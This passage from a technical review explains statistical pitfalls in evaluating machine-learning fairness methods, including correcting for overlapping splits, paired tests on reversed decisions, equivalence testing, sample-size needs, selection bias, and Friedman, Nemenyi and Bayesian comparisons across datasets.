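where σ² is the variance of a single result. The overlap also makes the results more alike, so S² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the first expression by the second shows that the variance of the mean is S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)), instead of S²/J.

The data can't reveal ρ directly. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose using the test set's share of the dataset, which is also the average overlap between two test sets. The corrected variance is then

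S² × (1/J + test records/training records).

For 50 splits with 70% of the records used for training, the correction raises the bracketed term from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.43 = 0.45. This makes the standard error √(0.449/0.02) = 4.7 times larger, so the uncorrected t statistic is too large by the same factor.

The table applies the formula to other numbers of splits, again with 70% of the data used for training. The last two columns give the smallest mean difference that would be significant at the 5% level, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences.

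| Splits | Uncorrected t too large by a factor of | Smallest significant difference, uncorrected | Smallest significant difference, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.24 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.72 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 0.28 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.20 | 1.31 |

Without the correction, almost any difference becomes significant with enough splits. When the correction is applied, the difference needed for significance hardly changes after about 20 splits, because more splits don't add more people.

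The correction is approximate because it accounts for the overlap between test sets but assumes that which records are used for training matters little. When models are as sensitive to their training records as the random forests on COMPAS, the true correlation may be higher and the correction too small.

The formula is a reason for caution about the significance counts in earlier sections, although the studies don't include this recalculation. The factor of 4.7 doesn't apply exactly to Chen and colleagues' 50 splits, because they used an unpaired test to compare scores with and without a fairness method. An unpaired test is less sensitive, which offsets some of the inflation. But their test also treats the splits as independent, so the share of their combinations in which accuracy fell significantly, 66%, is probably too high as a prediction for new data. It is more reliable as a description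 of these datasets, since another 50 splits of them would probably give similar averages.

Chen and colleagues also counted drops that were large relative to the spread between runs. This count doesn't have the same problem, because an effect size divides the mean difference by the standard deviation, not by S/√J, and so stays about the same whether there are 50 splits or 500. With 70/30 splits, the overlap makes the standard deviation about 16% too small, which inflates the effect size by about a fifth however many splits there are.

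A large effect size can still fail the corrected test. With 50 splits, the test requires an effect of 1.35 standard deviations of the paired differences, above the 0.8 usually considered large.

### Standard deviation, standard error and range

Suppose a fairness method changes the demographic parity difference by an average of −0.03 over 50 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A paper could summarise this variation in several ways.

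| Summary | Value | What it describes | Effect of more splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | How far the result of one split typically is from the average | Stays about the same |
| Uncorrected standard error | 0.006 | How precisely 50 splits estimate the average over all splits of this dataset | Shrinks towards zero |
| Corrected standard error | 0.027 | Roughly how precise the average is for new data from the same population | Levels off at 0.026 |
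| Range | About 0.18 | The distance between the lowest and highest results | Grows |

The standard deviation is the most useful statistic for someone who will train only one model. If the changes follow a bell curve, the method would appear to increase disparity in almost a quarter of splits, even though it reduces disparity on average.

The uncorrected standard error of the average gives a t statistic of 5.3, while the corrected one gives 1.1. The method therefore almost certainly reduces the average disparity over splits of this dataset, but there is little evidence that it would do so on another sample of people.

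A range is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If results are normally distributed, the range averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.5 with fifty, so studies with more runs tend to report wider ranges. Ginjala and colleagues found that error rates for Black speakers had a range of 4.68 points over six seeds, which they describe as 2.7 times the width of a 95% bootstrap interval (1.76 points). But a 95% interval is almost four standard errors wide, while the range of six runs averages only 2.5 standard deviations. After adjusting for this difference, the standard deviation between seeds was about four times the standard error.

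They also calculated how far apart two systems' results must be to differ significantly when each system is trained only once. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, so the threshold is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations. For their main disparity measure, the gap between the worst and best ethnic groups' error rates divided by the overall error rate, the threshold was 0.30. They estimated the standard deviation from only six runs, so they consider the threshold accurate only to an order of magnitude.

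## Deciding whether a fairness gain is larger than the noise

Suppose a bank tests two models on the same 300 German Credit borrowers, 93 coded as women and 207 as men. The unconstrained model approves 66 women and 166 men, so its demographic parity difference is 0.092. A fairness method then changes seven women's predictions from "bad" to "good" and two from "good" to "bad", and leaves the men's unchanged, which reduces the difference to 0.038. All the evidence for this improvement comes from nine women, because the two models agree about everyone else.

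### Counting the reversed decisions

Give each woman a score of +1 if her prediction became "good", −1 if it became "bad" and 0 if it stayed the same. The average score is the change in the women's approval rate, (7 − 2)/93 = 0.054. In general, if *b* of the *n* people in a group gain the positive prediction and *c* lose it, then

change = (b − c)/n, variance of the change = [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n.

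The standard error is 0.032, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.009 to 0.116 and includes zero. If the men's predictions had changed too, one would do the same calculation for them and add the two variances.

With only nine reversals, the exact McNemar test is safer than the normal interval. If the method had no tendency to favour women, each reversal would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Nine tosses split 7 to 2 or more unevenly in 92 of the 512 possible outcomes, so the p-value is 0.18.

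The true positive rate counts only good borrowers. Suppose three of the seven newly approved women and one of the two newly refused women were good borrowers. The change in the women's true positive rate then depends on four people. Even if all four reversals had been in the same direction, the p-value would have been 0.125, so this test set could not have produced a significant result.

The exact test covers one group at a time. When both groups change, a permutation test can compare the observed change in the gap with the changes produced by swapping the two models' predictions for randomly chosen people. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) compared two groups under one model. In a simulation where the groups had equal false negative rates, a test on the raw difference reported a gap 10.8% of the time. The paper recommends first dividing the difference by its standard error,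 and this method also worked much better than a bootstrap. Dividing by the standard error seems sensible for paired changes too.

All these calculations treat both trained models as fixed. A claim about the method in general also requires repeating the comparison over several splits and seeds, with the correction for overlapping splits from the previous section.

### Why overlapping error bars mislead

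Many papers draw an error bar around each model's disparity and call the models indistinguishable if the bars overlap. In the example, the separate 95% intervals run from −0.015 to 0.199 and from −0.064 to 0.140. They overlap for most of their length, but they would do so even if the improvement were real.

The rule that overlapping error bars mean no significant difference is wrong even for models tested on different people. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, explains that the squares of independent errors add. If each result has an error bar of ±1, the difference has an error bar of ±1.41, so two results that differ by 1.5 are significantly different although their bars overlap. When Nicholls informally polled scientists with such a chart, a large majority got it wrong. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation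 in Ecology and Evolution* lists the same rule among misreadings of confidence intervals.

When both models are tested on the same people, the rule is even less reliable. The variance of the difference is then

var(A) + var(B) − 2r √(var(A) × var(B)),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. The two models' predictions for women have a correlation of 0.76. As a result, the standard error of the change is 0.032 instead of the 0.075 one would get by treating the results as independent.

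If the method had approved the same seven extra women and refused none, the separate intervals would still overlap heavily, but the exact p-value would be 0.016.

### Accuracy and disparity together

Every reversed decision also changes accuracy, since it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one or vice versa. In the example, approving three good and four bad borrowers and refusing one of each adds one mistake overall. Accuracy falls from 0.700 to 0.697, a change of −0.003 with a standard error of 0.010.

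It helps to plot the two changes as one point, with accuracy on one axis and disparity on the other, and to draw a region around it that should contain the true pair of changes 95% of the time. The simplest region is a rectangle made from two 97.5% intervals. An ellipse is more precise when the two changes are strongly correlated. One can estimate its shape with the bootstrap, using the same resampled records for both models. The region's position then determines which of four verdicts applies. The last row of the table is the German Credit example, and the other rows are made up.

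| Verdict | Change in accuracy | Change in disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Better on both | 0.002 to 0.020 | −0.090 to −0.020 |
| A trade | −0.030 to −0.006 | −0.090 to −0.020 |
| Worse on both | −0.030 to −0.006 | 0.010 to 0.060 |
| Undecided | −0.026 to 0.019 | −0.125 to 0.017 |

A trade can also go the other way, with accuracy and disparity both rising. The Fairea regions described earlier sort results similarly, but they use single points, so chance alone can move a method from one region to another.

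The disparity in this plot should be the absolute value of the gap. If a gap of 0.05 in men's favour becomes a gap of 0.05 in women's favour, the signed gap changes by 0.10, but the model is no fairer. In the example, the measured gap favours men both before and after, so the signed and absolute gaps change by the same amount.

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a formal test for the verdict "better on both". They had US discrimination law in mind, where an organisation may have to abandon a policy if a less discriminatory one would serve its interests equally well. The analyst

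1. divides the data into training and test records;
2. uses the training records to find a candidate model that might improve on the existing one;
3. tests on the other records whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and also has a smaller disparity;
4. repeats this with several splits and takes the median p-value.

The analyst claims an improvement only if the median is below half the usual level, so below 0.025 instead of 0.05. This strict limit keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% however much the splits overlap. It also protects against an analyst who tries many splits and reports the best one. With ten independent tests, at least one would come out significant by chance 40% of the time. (Overlapping splits would make this somewhat less likely.)

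Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital algorithm that selects patients for extra care. They found that its disparity could fall substantially without any loss of accuracy. They could not establish that accuracy could rise substantially without making the algorithm less fair.

### Showing that accuracy did not fall

In the example, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.023 to 0.016. A paper could correctly report that the method caused "no significant loss of accuracy", even though it may have lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points.

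*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better approach, in which the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. For accuracy, only a loss matters, so one test is enough. The lower end of a 90% interval for the change in accuracy must lie above the chosen margin, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an excessive loss at 5%.

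In the example, the lower end is −0.0198, so the method passes with a margin of two points and fails with a margin of one. The margin has to be set in advance because anyone who chose it after seeing this result could get either answer.

With a one-point margin, a method that reverses 3% of all decisions and has no true effect on accuracy would need about 1,900 test records to have an 80% chance of passing. That is nearly twice as many records as German Credit contains.

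*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a result can pass both a test for a difference and a test for equivalence, or neither. With 100,000 test records, a loss of 0.2 points would be statistically significant and also well within a one-point margin. The German Credit result does not show a loss, but it also does not rule out a loss of one point or more.

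### How many test records a gain of 0.05 needs

The number of records needed depends mainly on how many decisions the method reverses. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.05 at the 5% level, the required number of test records in each group is about

7.85 × (variance of one person's score, added over the groups that change) / 0.05².

The table gives the result when only one group's decisions change, and when both groups' decisions change and each contributes half of the gain.

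| Share of decisions reversed | Only one group changes | Both groups change, records in each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 310 |
| 10% | 310 | 620 |
| 20% | 620 | 1,250 |

If the researcher tested the two models on different people, the number needed would rise to about 2,100 people in each group, assuming approval rates of around 75% to 80%.

The method applied to the German Credit dataset reversed about 10% of the women's predictions. With 93 women in the test set, the chance of detecting a true fairness gain of 0.05 was only about one in three. Detecting a gain of the same size in true positive rates would require 310 women with good credit, but the whole dataset has 201.

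*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding formula for a single model's gap. In its example, which predicts high incomes from US census data, an auditor needs 855 records to detect a gap of 0.09 in selection rates between Black and white people, and 1,379 to detect a gap of 0.11 in true positive rates. These totals assume that the auditor can draw roughly half the sample from each group, which is the best split here. Black people made up 7% of the data, so with an ordinary random sample the formula would require about 3,400 records to detect the first gap.

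Many evaluations use much smaller samples. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness benchmark for models that predict patients' risks, has 78 subgroups. The median subgroup has 308 test patients, and the smallest has 30. *KAISEN* reports that detecting a gap of 0.05 takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, but this figure is hard to interpret because the same table gives 0.016 as the smallest detectable gap at that size.

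### Comparing a method with the attainable curve

A method can improve on the unconstrained model and still fall short of the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Checking this requires an estimate of the trade-off curve that accounts for sampling error. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) provides such an estimate for models of a given type, such as logistic regressions or a particular neural network.

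Tracing such a curve usually means training dozens of models, each with a different weight λ on the fairness penalty (λ plays the same role as η in the prejudice remover). Taufiq and colleagues instead train a single model that takes λ as an extra input. For each batch of training records, they draw a random λ between one millionth and ten, and the model learns to predict well under that penalty. The user can then trace the whole curve without further training by entering many values of λ. At each value, the predictions are close to those of a model trained for that value alone.

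The next step uses held-out records to allow for sampling error. Suppose that at one value of λ the model has an accuracy of 0.66 and a demographic parity difference of 0.15 on 617 held-out defendants, a tenth of COMPAS. If the two groups are equally large, normal intervals imply that the true accuracy is at least 0.62 and the true disparity at most 0.23, with 95% confidence in both statements together. Since this model is attainable, the lowest attainable disparity at an accuracy of at least 0.62 is also at most 0.23.

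This upper limit holds even if the model is poor, although it will then be higher than necessary. The lower limit is much less secure because a better model may exist, so Taufiq and colleagues have to guess how far theirs is from the best. They train a few ordinary models, usually two, at random settings. If any of these does better than theirs, they move the lower limit down by the largest difference.

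On the chart, results above the upper limit are "suboptimal", those between the two limits are "permissible", and those below the lower limit are "unlikely". Taufiq and colleagues classified the results of seven methods this way on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and a set of online comments. The first set of figures uses each method's measured accuracy and disparity without adjustment. The second also allows for sampling error in those measurements, so a result counts as suboptimal only if even its best plausible values lie above the upper limit. Each cell gives the percentages of results that were suboptimal / permissible / unlikely, averaged over datasets and disparity measures.

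| Method | At face value | Allowing for the method's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 45 / 51 / 3 | 20 / 79 / 0 |
| Randomised thresholds | 35 / 65 / 0 | 23 / 77 / 0 |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33 / 66 / 0 | 25 / 71 / 5 |
| Reductions | 21 / 79 / 0 | 18 / 82 / 0 |
| Linear penalty | 14 / 85 / 1 | 11 / 81 / 8 |
| Kernel density penalty | 3 / 97 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Separate models, same penalty as the single model | 2 / 98 / 0 | 2 / 95 / 3 |

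The reductions method turns the fairness constraint into a series of weighted classification problems. The four penalty methods differ in how they approximate the disparity during training. For adversarial debiasing, more than half of the apparent failures could be due to sampling error. About a fifth to a quarter of the results from the first three methods still fell short after allowing for sampling error, so the limits can detect real weaknesses.

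Such weaknesses are harder to detect on small datasets. For demographic parity, 87% of the results from reductions were suboptimal on Adult but only 17% on COMPAS, which has about an eighth as many records. Some of this difference may come from the data, but the wider limits on a small dataset also make it easier for a result to count as permissible. A permissible result on COMPAS is therefore weaker evidence that a method works well than one on Adult.

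The "unlikely" figures may be unreliable. Allowing for a method's own error should never increase them, yet they rise for three methods, probably because the two sets of figures use different kinds of interval. Also, in one table for COMPAS, 80% of the separately trained models fall below the lower limit for equalized odds (here the average of the two gaps), while in another table only 10% do. If the 80% is correct, the lower limit was badly wrong in that case.

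The guarantee holds only if the held-out records come from the same population as future cases and were not used in training. It also applies to one accuracy level at a time, so if a user inspects 40 points on the curve, some of the limits will probably be wrong. Small datasets also have few records to set aside. A tenth of German Credit is 100 borrowers, too few to measure even accuracy to within nine points.

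Others estimate the limit directly from the data. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, derive tests of whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative and whether leaving a feature out of training is optimal. Liu (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extends the approach to data that record outcomes only for selected people. Such data are common in lending, where nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

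### The fairest of many models

Researchers often train many models and report the one with the lowest disparity on the test set. That model probably looks fairer than it is, because choosing this way favours models whose sampling errors happened to make the disparity smaller.

Suppose every model approves 65% of women and 80% of men in the population, so each has a true gap of 0.15. On a German Credit test set, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.057. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, the fairest model would on average look like this:

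| Models compared | Lowest gap on the test set | The same model's gap on new people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

With 200 models, the disparity appears to halve even though all the models are equally fair. When the models differ in fairness, the choice partly reflects those differences, but the chosen model's score still overstates its fairness on average. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct this because it ignores how the researcher chose the model.

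The remedy is to choose the model on validation records and measure its disparity once, on test records that weren't used to choose it. The test score then avoids the optimistic bias that selection gives the validation score. The same rule applies to choosing thresholds, the value of λ and the best of several fairness methods.

On a small dataset, nested cross-validation uses the records more efficiently than fixed validation and test sets. It repeats the whole process, including model selection, within each training set, so every record can be used for testing. The result measures the performance of the selection procedure rather than of a single model.

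### Choosing the measure afterwards

Researchers can also search among measures and groups, instead of models, for the result they want. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) distinguish between keeping the measure while searching for a sensitive attribute that gives the desired result and keeping the attribute while searching for a measure. In their MEPS example, four of twelve measures suggested bias against white people and eight suggested bias against Black people, so someone who reported only one measure could have argued either way.

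They also tested 134 yes/no attributes. At the 5% level, about seven would appear to show a disparity even if none existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.05/134, which makes each interval 1.8 times as wide. For race, only the gap in selection rates remained significant:

| Measure | Difference | 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |
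| Error rate | −6.4 points | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| True positive rate | −12.1 points | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |

A company could abuse the correction for multiple comparisons to hide a disparity, by testing dozens of irrelevant attributes until the corrected interval for race includes zero. Researchers therefore need to choose their comparisons before they see the results.

A corrected significance threshold is also hard to meet when few decisions change. A paper that compares eight methods on three measures makes 24 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0021. In the German Credit example, no method that reversed only nine decisions could meet it, because the p-value would be 0.0039 even if all nine reversals went the same way. A paper can avoid this problem by naming one main comparison in advance and reporting the others as exploratory.

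The way researchers evaluate a model can change its fairness score, even when the model and the fairness measure stay the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) evaluated each of 61,440 models of public health insurance coverage in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared the largest racial group with everyone else or compared all groups separately, whether they included small groups, and whether they used all the test records or only some, such as those from Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the equalized odds difference varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model had a difference of 0.638 in the standard evaluation and zero in another.

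Much of this spread probably comes from tiny groups, as in Narla's COMPAS results. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training records. How the researchers split the data influenced disparity more than any of their other design decisions. This may also reflect which members of tiny groups ended up in the test set.

One recommendation is to report the results of every reasonable evaluation. Meding and Hagendorff are more cautious about reporting every measure, because different measures are based on different ideas of fairness and can contradict each other. They prefer measures that the researcher has justified in advance. The two recommendations are compatible if a paper names its main measure first and puts the alternatives in an appendix.

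### What to report for one dataset

The core of a report can fit in a small table. For the German Credit example, it would be:

| | Unconstrained model | Fairness method | Paired change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 210/300 = 0.700 | 209/300 = 0.697 | −0.003 (−0.023 to 0.016) |
| Women approved | 66/93 = 0.710 | 71/93 = 0.763 | 0.054 (−0.009 to 0.116) |
| Men approved | 166/207 = 0.802 | 166/207 = 0.802 | 0 (no decisions changed) |
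| Demographic parity difference | 0.092 | 0.038 | −0.054 (−0.116 to 0.009) |

The text around the table should give:

- the version of the dataset, how the researchers coded the groups and the outcome, and how many people in each group had each outcome;
- the main disparity measure, the accuracy margin and the smallest gain worth having, all chosen before testing;
- how many decisions the method reversed in each group and in which direction, with an exact p-value if there were few;
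- the joint verdict on accuracy and disparity, including "undecided" where that is the result;
- the smallest gain that the test set had a good chance of detecting;
- how many models, settings, measures and groups the researchers tried, and which records they used to choose among them;
- the spread over repeated splits and seeds, with the number of each;
- the individual predictions of both models, with group and outcome, so that others can calculate different measures.

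## Combining results over many datasets

A study that tests a method on 100 splits of each of five datasets has 500 results, but from only five datasets. Adding splits gives a more precise estimate of how the method performs on each dataset, but only adding datasets can show how it is likely to perform on others.

Suppose a method's true effect on disparity varies between datasets with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The average effect over five datasets then has a standard error of 4/√5 = 1.8 points, even if the researchers measure each effect perfectly. With 44 datasets, the standard error is 0.6 points.

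Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, treats the number of datasets as the sample size. Repeated splits of a dataset are used only to get one reliable score for it, so the overlap between splits does not inflate the significance of the result.

The simplest test counts wins. If two methods are equally good, each has an even chance of winning on any dataset, so with five datasets the chance that either one wins on all of them is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Five wins out of five are not quite significant at the 5% level, although Demšar's table of critical values lists them as significant. Six wins out of six are significant, with a p-value of 0.031. The benchmark by Friedler and colleagues had five datasets, so even a method that won on all of them would not have reached significance on this test.

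### What each summary leaves out

The table uses invented numbers to show how much three fairness methods change the demographic parity difference, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean less disparity than with the unconstrained model, and the largest reduction gets rank 1.

| Dataset | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −3 | −1 |
| B | −7 | −3 | −1 |
| C | −9 | −4 | −2 |
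| D | +6 | −3 | −1 |
| E | +8 | −2 | 0 |
| F | +4 | +9 | −1 |
| **Mean change** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Median change** | −1.5 | −3 | −1 |
| **Fell / same / rose** | 3 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
| **Average rank** | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

All three methods have the same mean change in disparity, but P greatly reduces disparity on three datasets and increases it on the other three. Q has the best median, which does not reflect its nine-point increase on dataset F. R never increases disparity, yet it has the worst average rank. Ranks record only the order of the methods, so P's eight-point increase on dataset E and R's one-point reduction on dataset A both rank third and count equally.

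A mean also gives a percentage point the same weight in every dataset, even though a two-point reduction removes most of a 3-point gap and hardly changes a 30-point gap.

To compare two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and then compares the rank totals of the increases and the reductions. For Q against the unconstrained model, the increase on F has rank 6, and the ranks of the five reductions add up to 15. An increase of 90 points would also have had rank 6, so one extreme dataset can't dominate the result. With six datasets, the result is significant only if every change is in the same direction.

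Some studies count a win only if it is statistically significant on that dataset. Demšar objects that if one method beat another on 1,000 datasets out of 1,000, it would clearly be better, even if no single win was significant.

Researchers should choose how to summarise their results before they see them. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival on 18 datasets. They combined the results in 288 ways, varying the datasets, the performance measure, how they handled failed runs and how they summarised the results. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and another four came second in at least one.

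### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Testing every pair of methods separately produces false alarms when there are many methods. Demšar's procedure therefore begins with the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would by chance. For *k* methods on *N* datasets, with average ranks R₁ to R_k, the test statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4].

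If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

FairGround compared eight methods, counting the baseline, which gives a q of 3.031 at the 5% level. The last column below uses a smaller q of 2.690, which applies when a study only compares each fairness method with the baseline and so makes seven comparisons instead of 28.

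| Datasets | Critical difference, all pairs | Critical difference, baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.70 | 4.17 |
| 20 | 2.35 | 2.08 |
| 44 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

With five datasets, a method that came first every time would differ significantly only from methods with an average rank of 5.70 or worse. (The formula is also only approximate for so few datasets.)

The Friedman test can be significant even when the Nemenyi test can't identify any pair that differs. This happened when Demšar compared four versions of a decision tree on 14 datasets. The best and worst average ranks were 1.18 apart, less than the Nemenyi test's critical difference of 1.25. Comparing the tuned versions only with the untuned one lowered the critical difference to 1.16, so the best version was significantly better than the untuned one. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*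 (García and Herrera, 2008) covers more powerful procedures for studies that need to compare every pair.

### Scenarios that share a source

FairGround has 136 scenarios but only 44 datasets. Using N = 136 would reduce the critical difference from 1.58 to 0.90, and some differences would become significant just because each dataset counted about three times.

Scenarios from one dataset are not independent. When a dataset had two or three sensitive attributes, Simson and colleagues tested each attribute and each pair of attributes, so three attributes gave six scenarios. All six have the same people, features and outcome, so a method that works well for sex will probably also work well for sex combined with race.

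Data on different US states from one census survey are dependent in another way. Their sampling errors are independent because the states contain different people, but the questions and the outcome are the same, so a method that suits one state will probably suit the others. Results from fifty states can therefore provide strong evidence about that survey but little evidence about credit or school records.

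Ten of FairGround's datasets come from the same census survey, and four are versions of German Credit. If each group counts as one source, FairGround has at most 32 independent sources, which gives a critical difference of 1.86.

The simplest solution is to average a method's changes over all scenarios from each source and analyse the averages. Another is to choose one scenario per source in advance, and FairGround's selection procedure has an option for this. Analysts can keep every scenario in the analysis by using a bootstrap that resamples whole sources, or a hierarchical model (described below) with an extra level for the source.

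If each dataset has *m* scenarios whose results have a correlation of ρ, then *N* scenarios give about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With about three scenarios per dataset and a correlation of 0.5, FairGround's 136 scenarios would give about as much information as 66 independent ones.

### Why average ranks can mislead

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the Nemenyi test's result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the study. In one of their examples, method A has an accuracy of 50% on ten datasets and 80% on ten others, while method B has the reverse. A direct comparison finds no difference between them, with a p-value of 1.

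Adding three more methods changes the test's result. On the first ten datasets, all three rank between A and B, so A ranks four places below B. On the other ten, none ranks between them, so A ranks only one place above B. The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference is significant under the test.

The same thing happened with real results from 54 datasets. The researchers took seven classifiers and compared the same two within every set of four that included both. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten sets, although their scores never changed. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in every set.

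This matters for fairness studies because many include several variants of one method. On datasets where a new method beats a competitor, weaker variants of the new method can rank between the two, which exaggerates its lead. Benavoli and colleagues recommend running the Wilcoxon or sign test on each pair of methods and correcting for the number of pairs. Average ranks are still useful for describing the results.

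### Practical equivalence

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues against significance tests altogether, because a p-value is not the probability that two methods are equally good, and because adding datasets can make even a trivial difference significant.

Their Bayesian alternative starts with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For accuracy, they suggest one percentage point in either direction. The analysis then gives the probability that the first method is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are equivalent. They applied this analysis to five classifiers on 54 datasets, using a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test and a hierarchical model. The table shows the probability of equivalence for four pairs. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are refinements of naive Bayes, a simple classifier.

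| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | Bayesian signed-rank | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree and a slightly modified version | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| AODE and decision tree | 0.077 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The difference between the two decision trees is statistically significant but too small to matter. AODE and hidden naive Bayes do not differ significantly, and the Bayesian analysis adds good evidence that they are equivalent.

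A probability of 1.00 means that equivalence is almost certainly the most likely of the three outcomes on a new dataset. The two methods may still not be equivalent on some new datasets.

For fairness methods, the researcher must also choose a margin for disparity, which need not be one point. The choice of prior made little difference with 54 datasets, but it would matter more with five.

### Separating real differences from noise

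The two Bayesian analyses in the table above differ most on AODE and the decision tree. The signed-rank analysis uses only the average difference on each dataset, whereas the hierarchical model also accounts for how precise each average is. Demšar's tests rely on the assumption that every score is reliable. Accounting for precision is especially important in fairness studies, where the standard error may be many times larger on German Credit than on a census dataset.

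In the model from *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016), the change measured on each dataset is the true change plus noise, with a correction for overlapping splits. The true changes vary around an overall average. The variance of the measured changes is therefore roughly the variance of the true changes plus the average squared standard error, as in the correction Lum and colleagues proposed for groups.

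In the invented example, method P's changes have a variance of 61. If each change had a standard error of three points, noise would account for 9 of the 61, and the true changes would have a standard deviation of √52, or about 7.2 points. P would then really help on some datasets and do harm on others. But if each test group had 30 people and the method reversed a tenth of decisions, the standard error would be about eight points, and noise alone could explain all the variation, including the increases.

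The model also improves the estimate for each dataset by moving it towards the overall average:

estimate = w × measured change + (1 − w) × overall average,

w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true changes and *s* is the standard error on that dataset. Suppose the overall average is −2 points and τ is 2 points.

| Measured change | Large dataset (s = 0.5) | Small dataset (s = 3) |
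|---|---|---|
| −6 | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| +2 | +1.8 | −0.8 |

The estimate for the large dataset stays close to the measurement. For the small dataset, the measurement shows an increase of two points, but the estimate is a reduction of 0.8 points, because a noisy measurement is weak evidence that this dataset differs from the rest.

In simulations by Corani and colleagues, the usual estimate of the accuracy difference on a single dataset had a typical error of 1.9 points, even after ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. The hierarchical model reduced this to 1.3 points with five datasets and 1.1 with 50. In another simulation, the methods' accuracies differed by half a point on average. With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about a quarter of runs. The hierarchical model never found one, and it classified the methods as equivalent in about 40% of runs. However,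 it is less likely to detect a true difference only slightly larger than the margin for treating methods as equivalent.

The model assumes that the datasets have enough in common for results on one to tell us about another. If a method really does harm on one small, unusual dataset, the model may pull that result towards the average and hide the harm. With only five datasets, it also can't estimate τ well. A study should therefore report both the original and the adjusted measurements.

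### Summarising accuracy and disparity together

Most of these tests take one number per dataset, but a fairness method changes both accuracy and disparity. A researcher can compare accuracy at matched disparity, for the reason Cruz and Hardt gave, by using validation records to tune every method to the same limit, such as a demographic parity difference of 0.05. If a method has no setting to tune, the researcher can randomly mix its predictions with those of the unconstrained model. The match will be imperfect on small datasets, so the study should also report each method's disparity on the test records.

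Another option is to compare the area under each method's curve of accuracy against disparity. Dividing the area by the width of the disparity range gives the average accuracy over that range. The range must be the same for every method, and methods with similar averages can have curves that cross. Suppose one method has an accuracy of 0.80 at every disparity from 0 to 0.10, while another rises steadily from 0.76 to 0.84. Both average 0.80, but the first is better for someone who needs a disparity near zero.

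Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, combine performance and fairness in a score called fair efficiency. They average a performance measure *p* and a fairness measure *f*, each ranging from 0 to 1, over all decision thresholds and fairness settings, and then calculate 2pf/(p + f).

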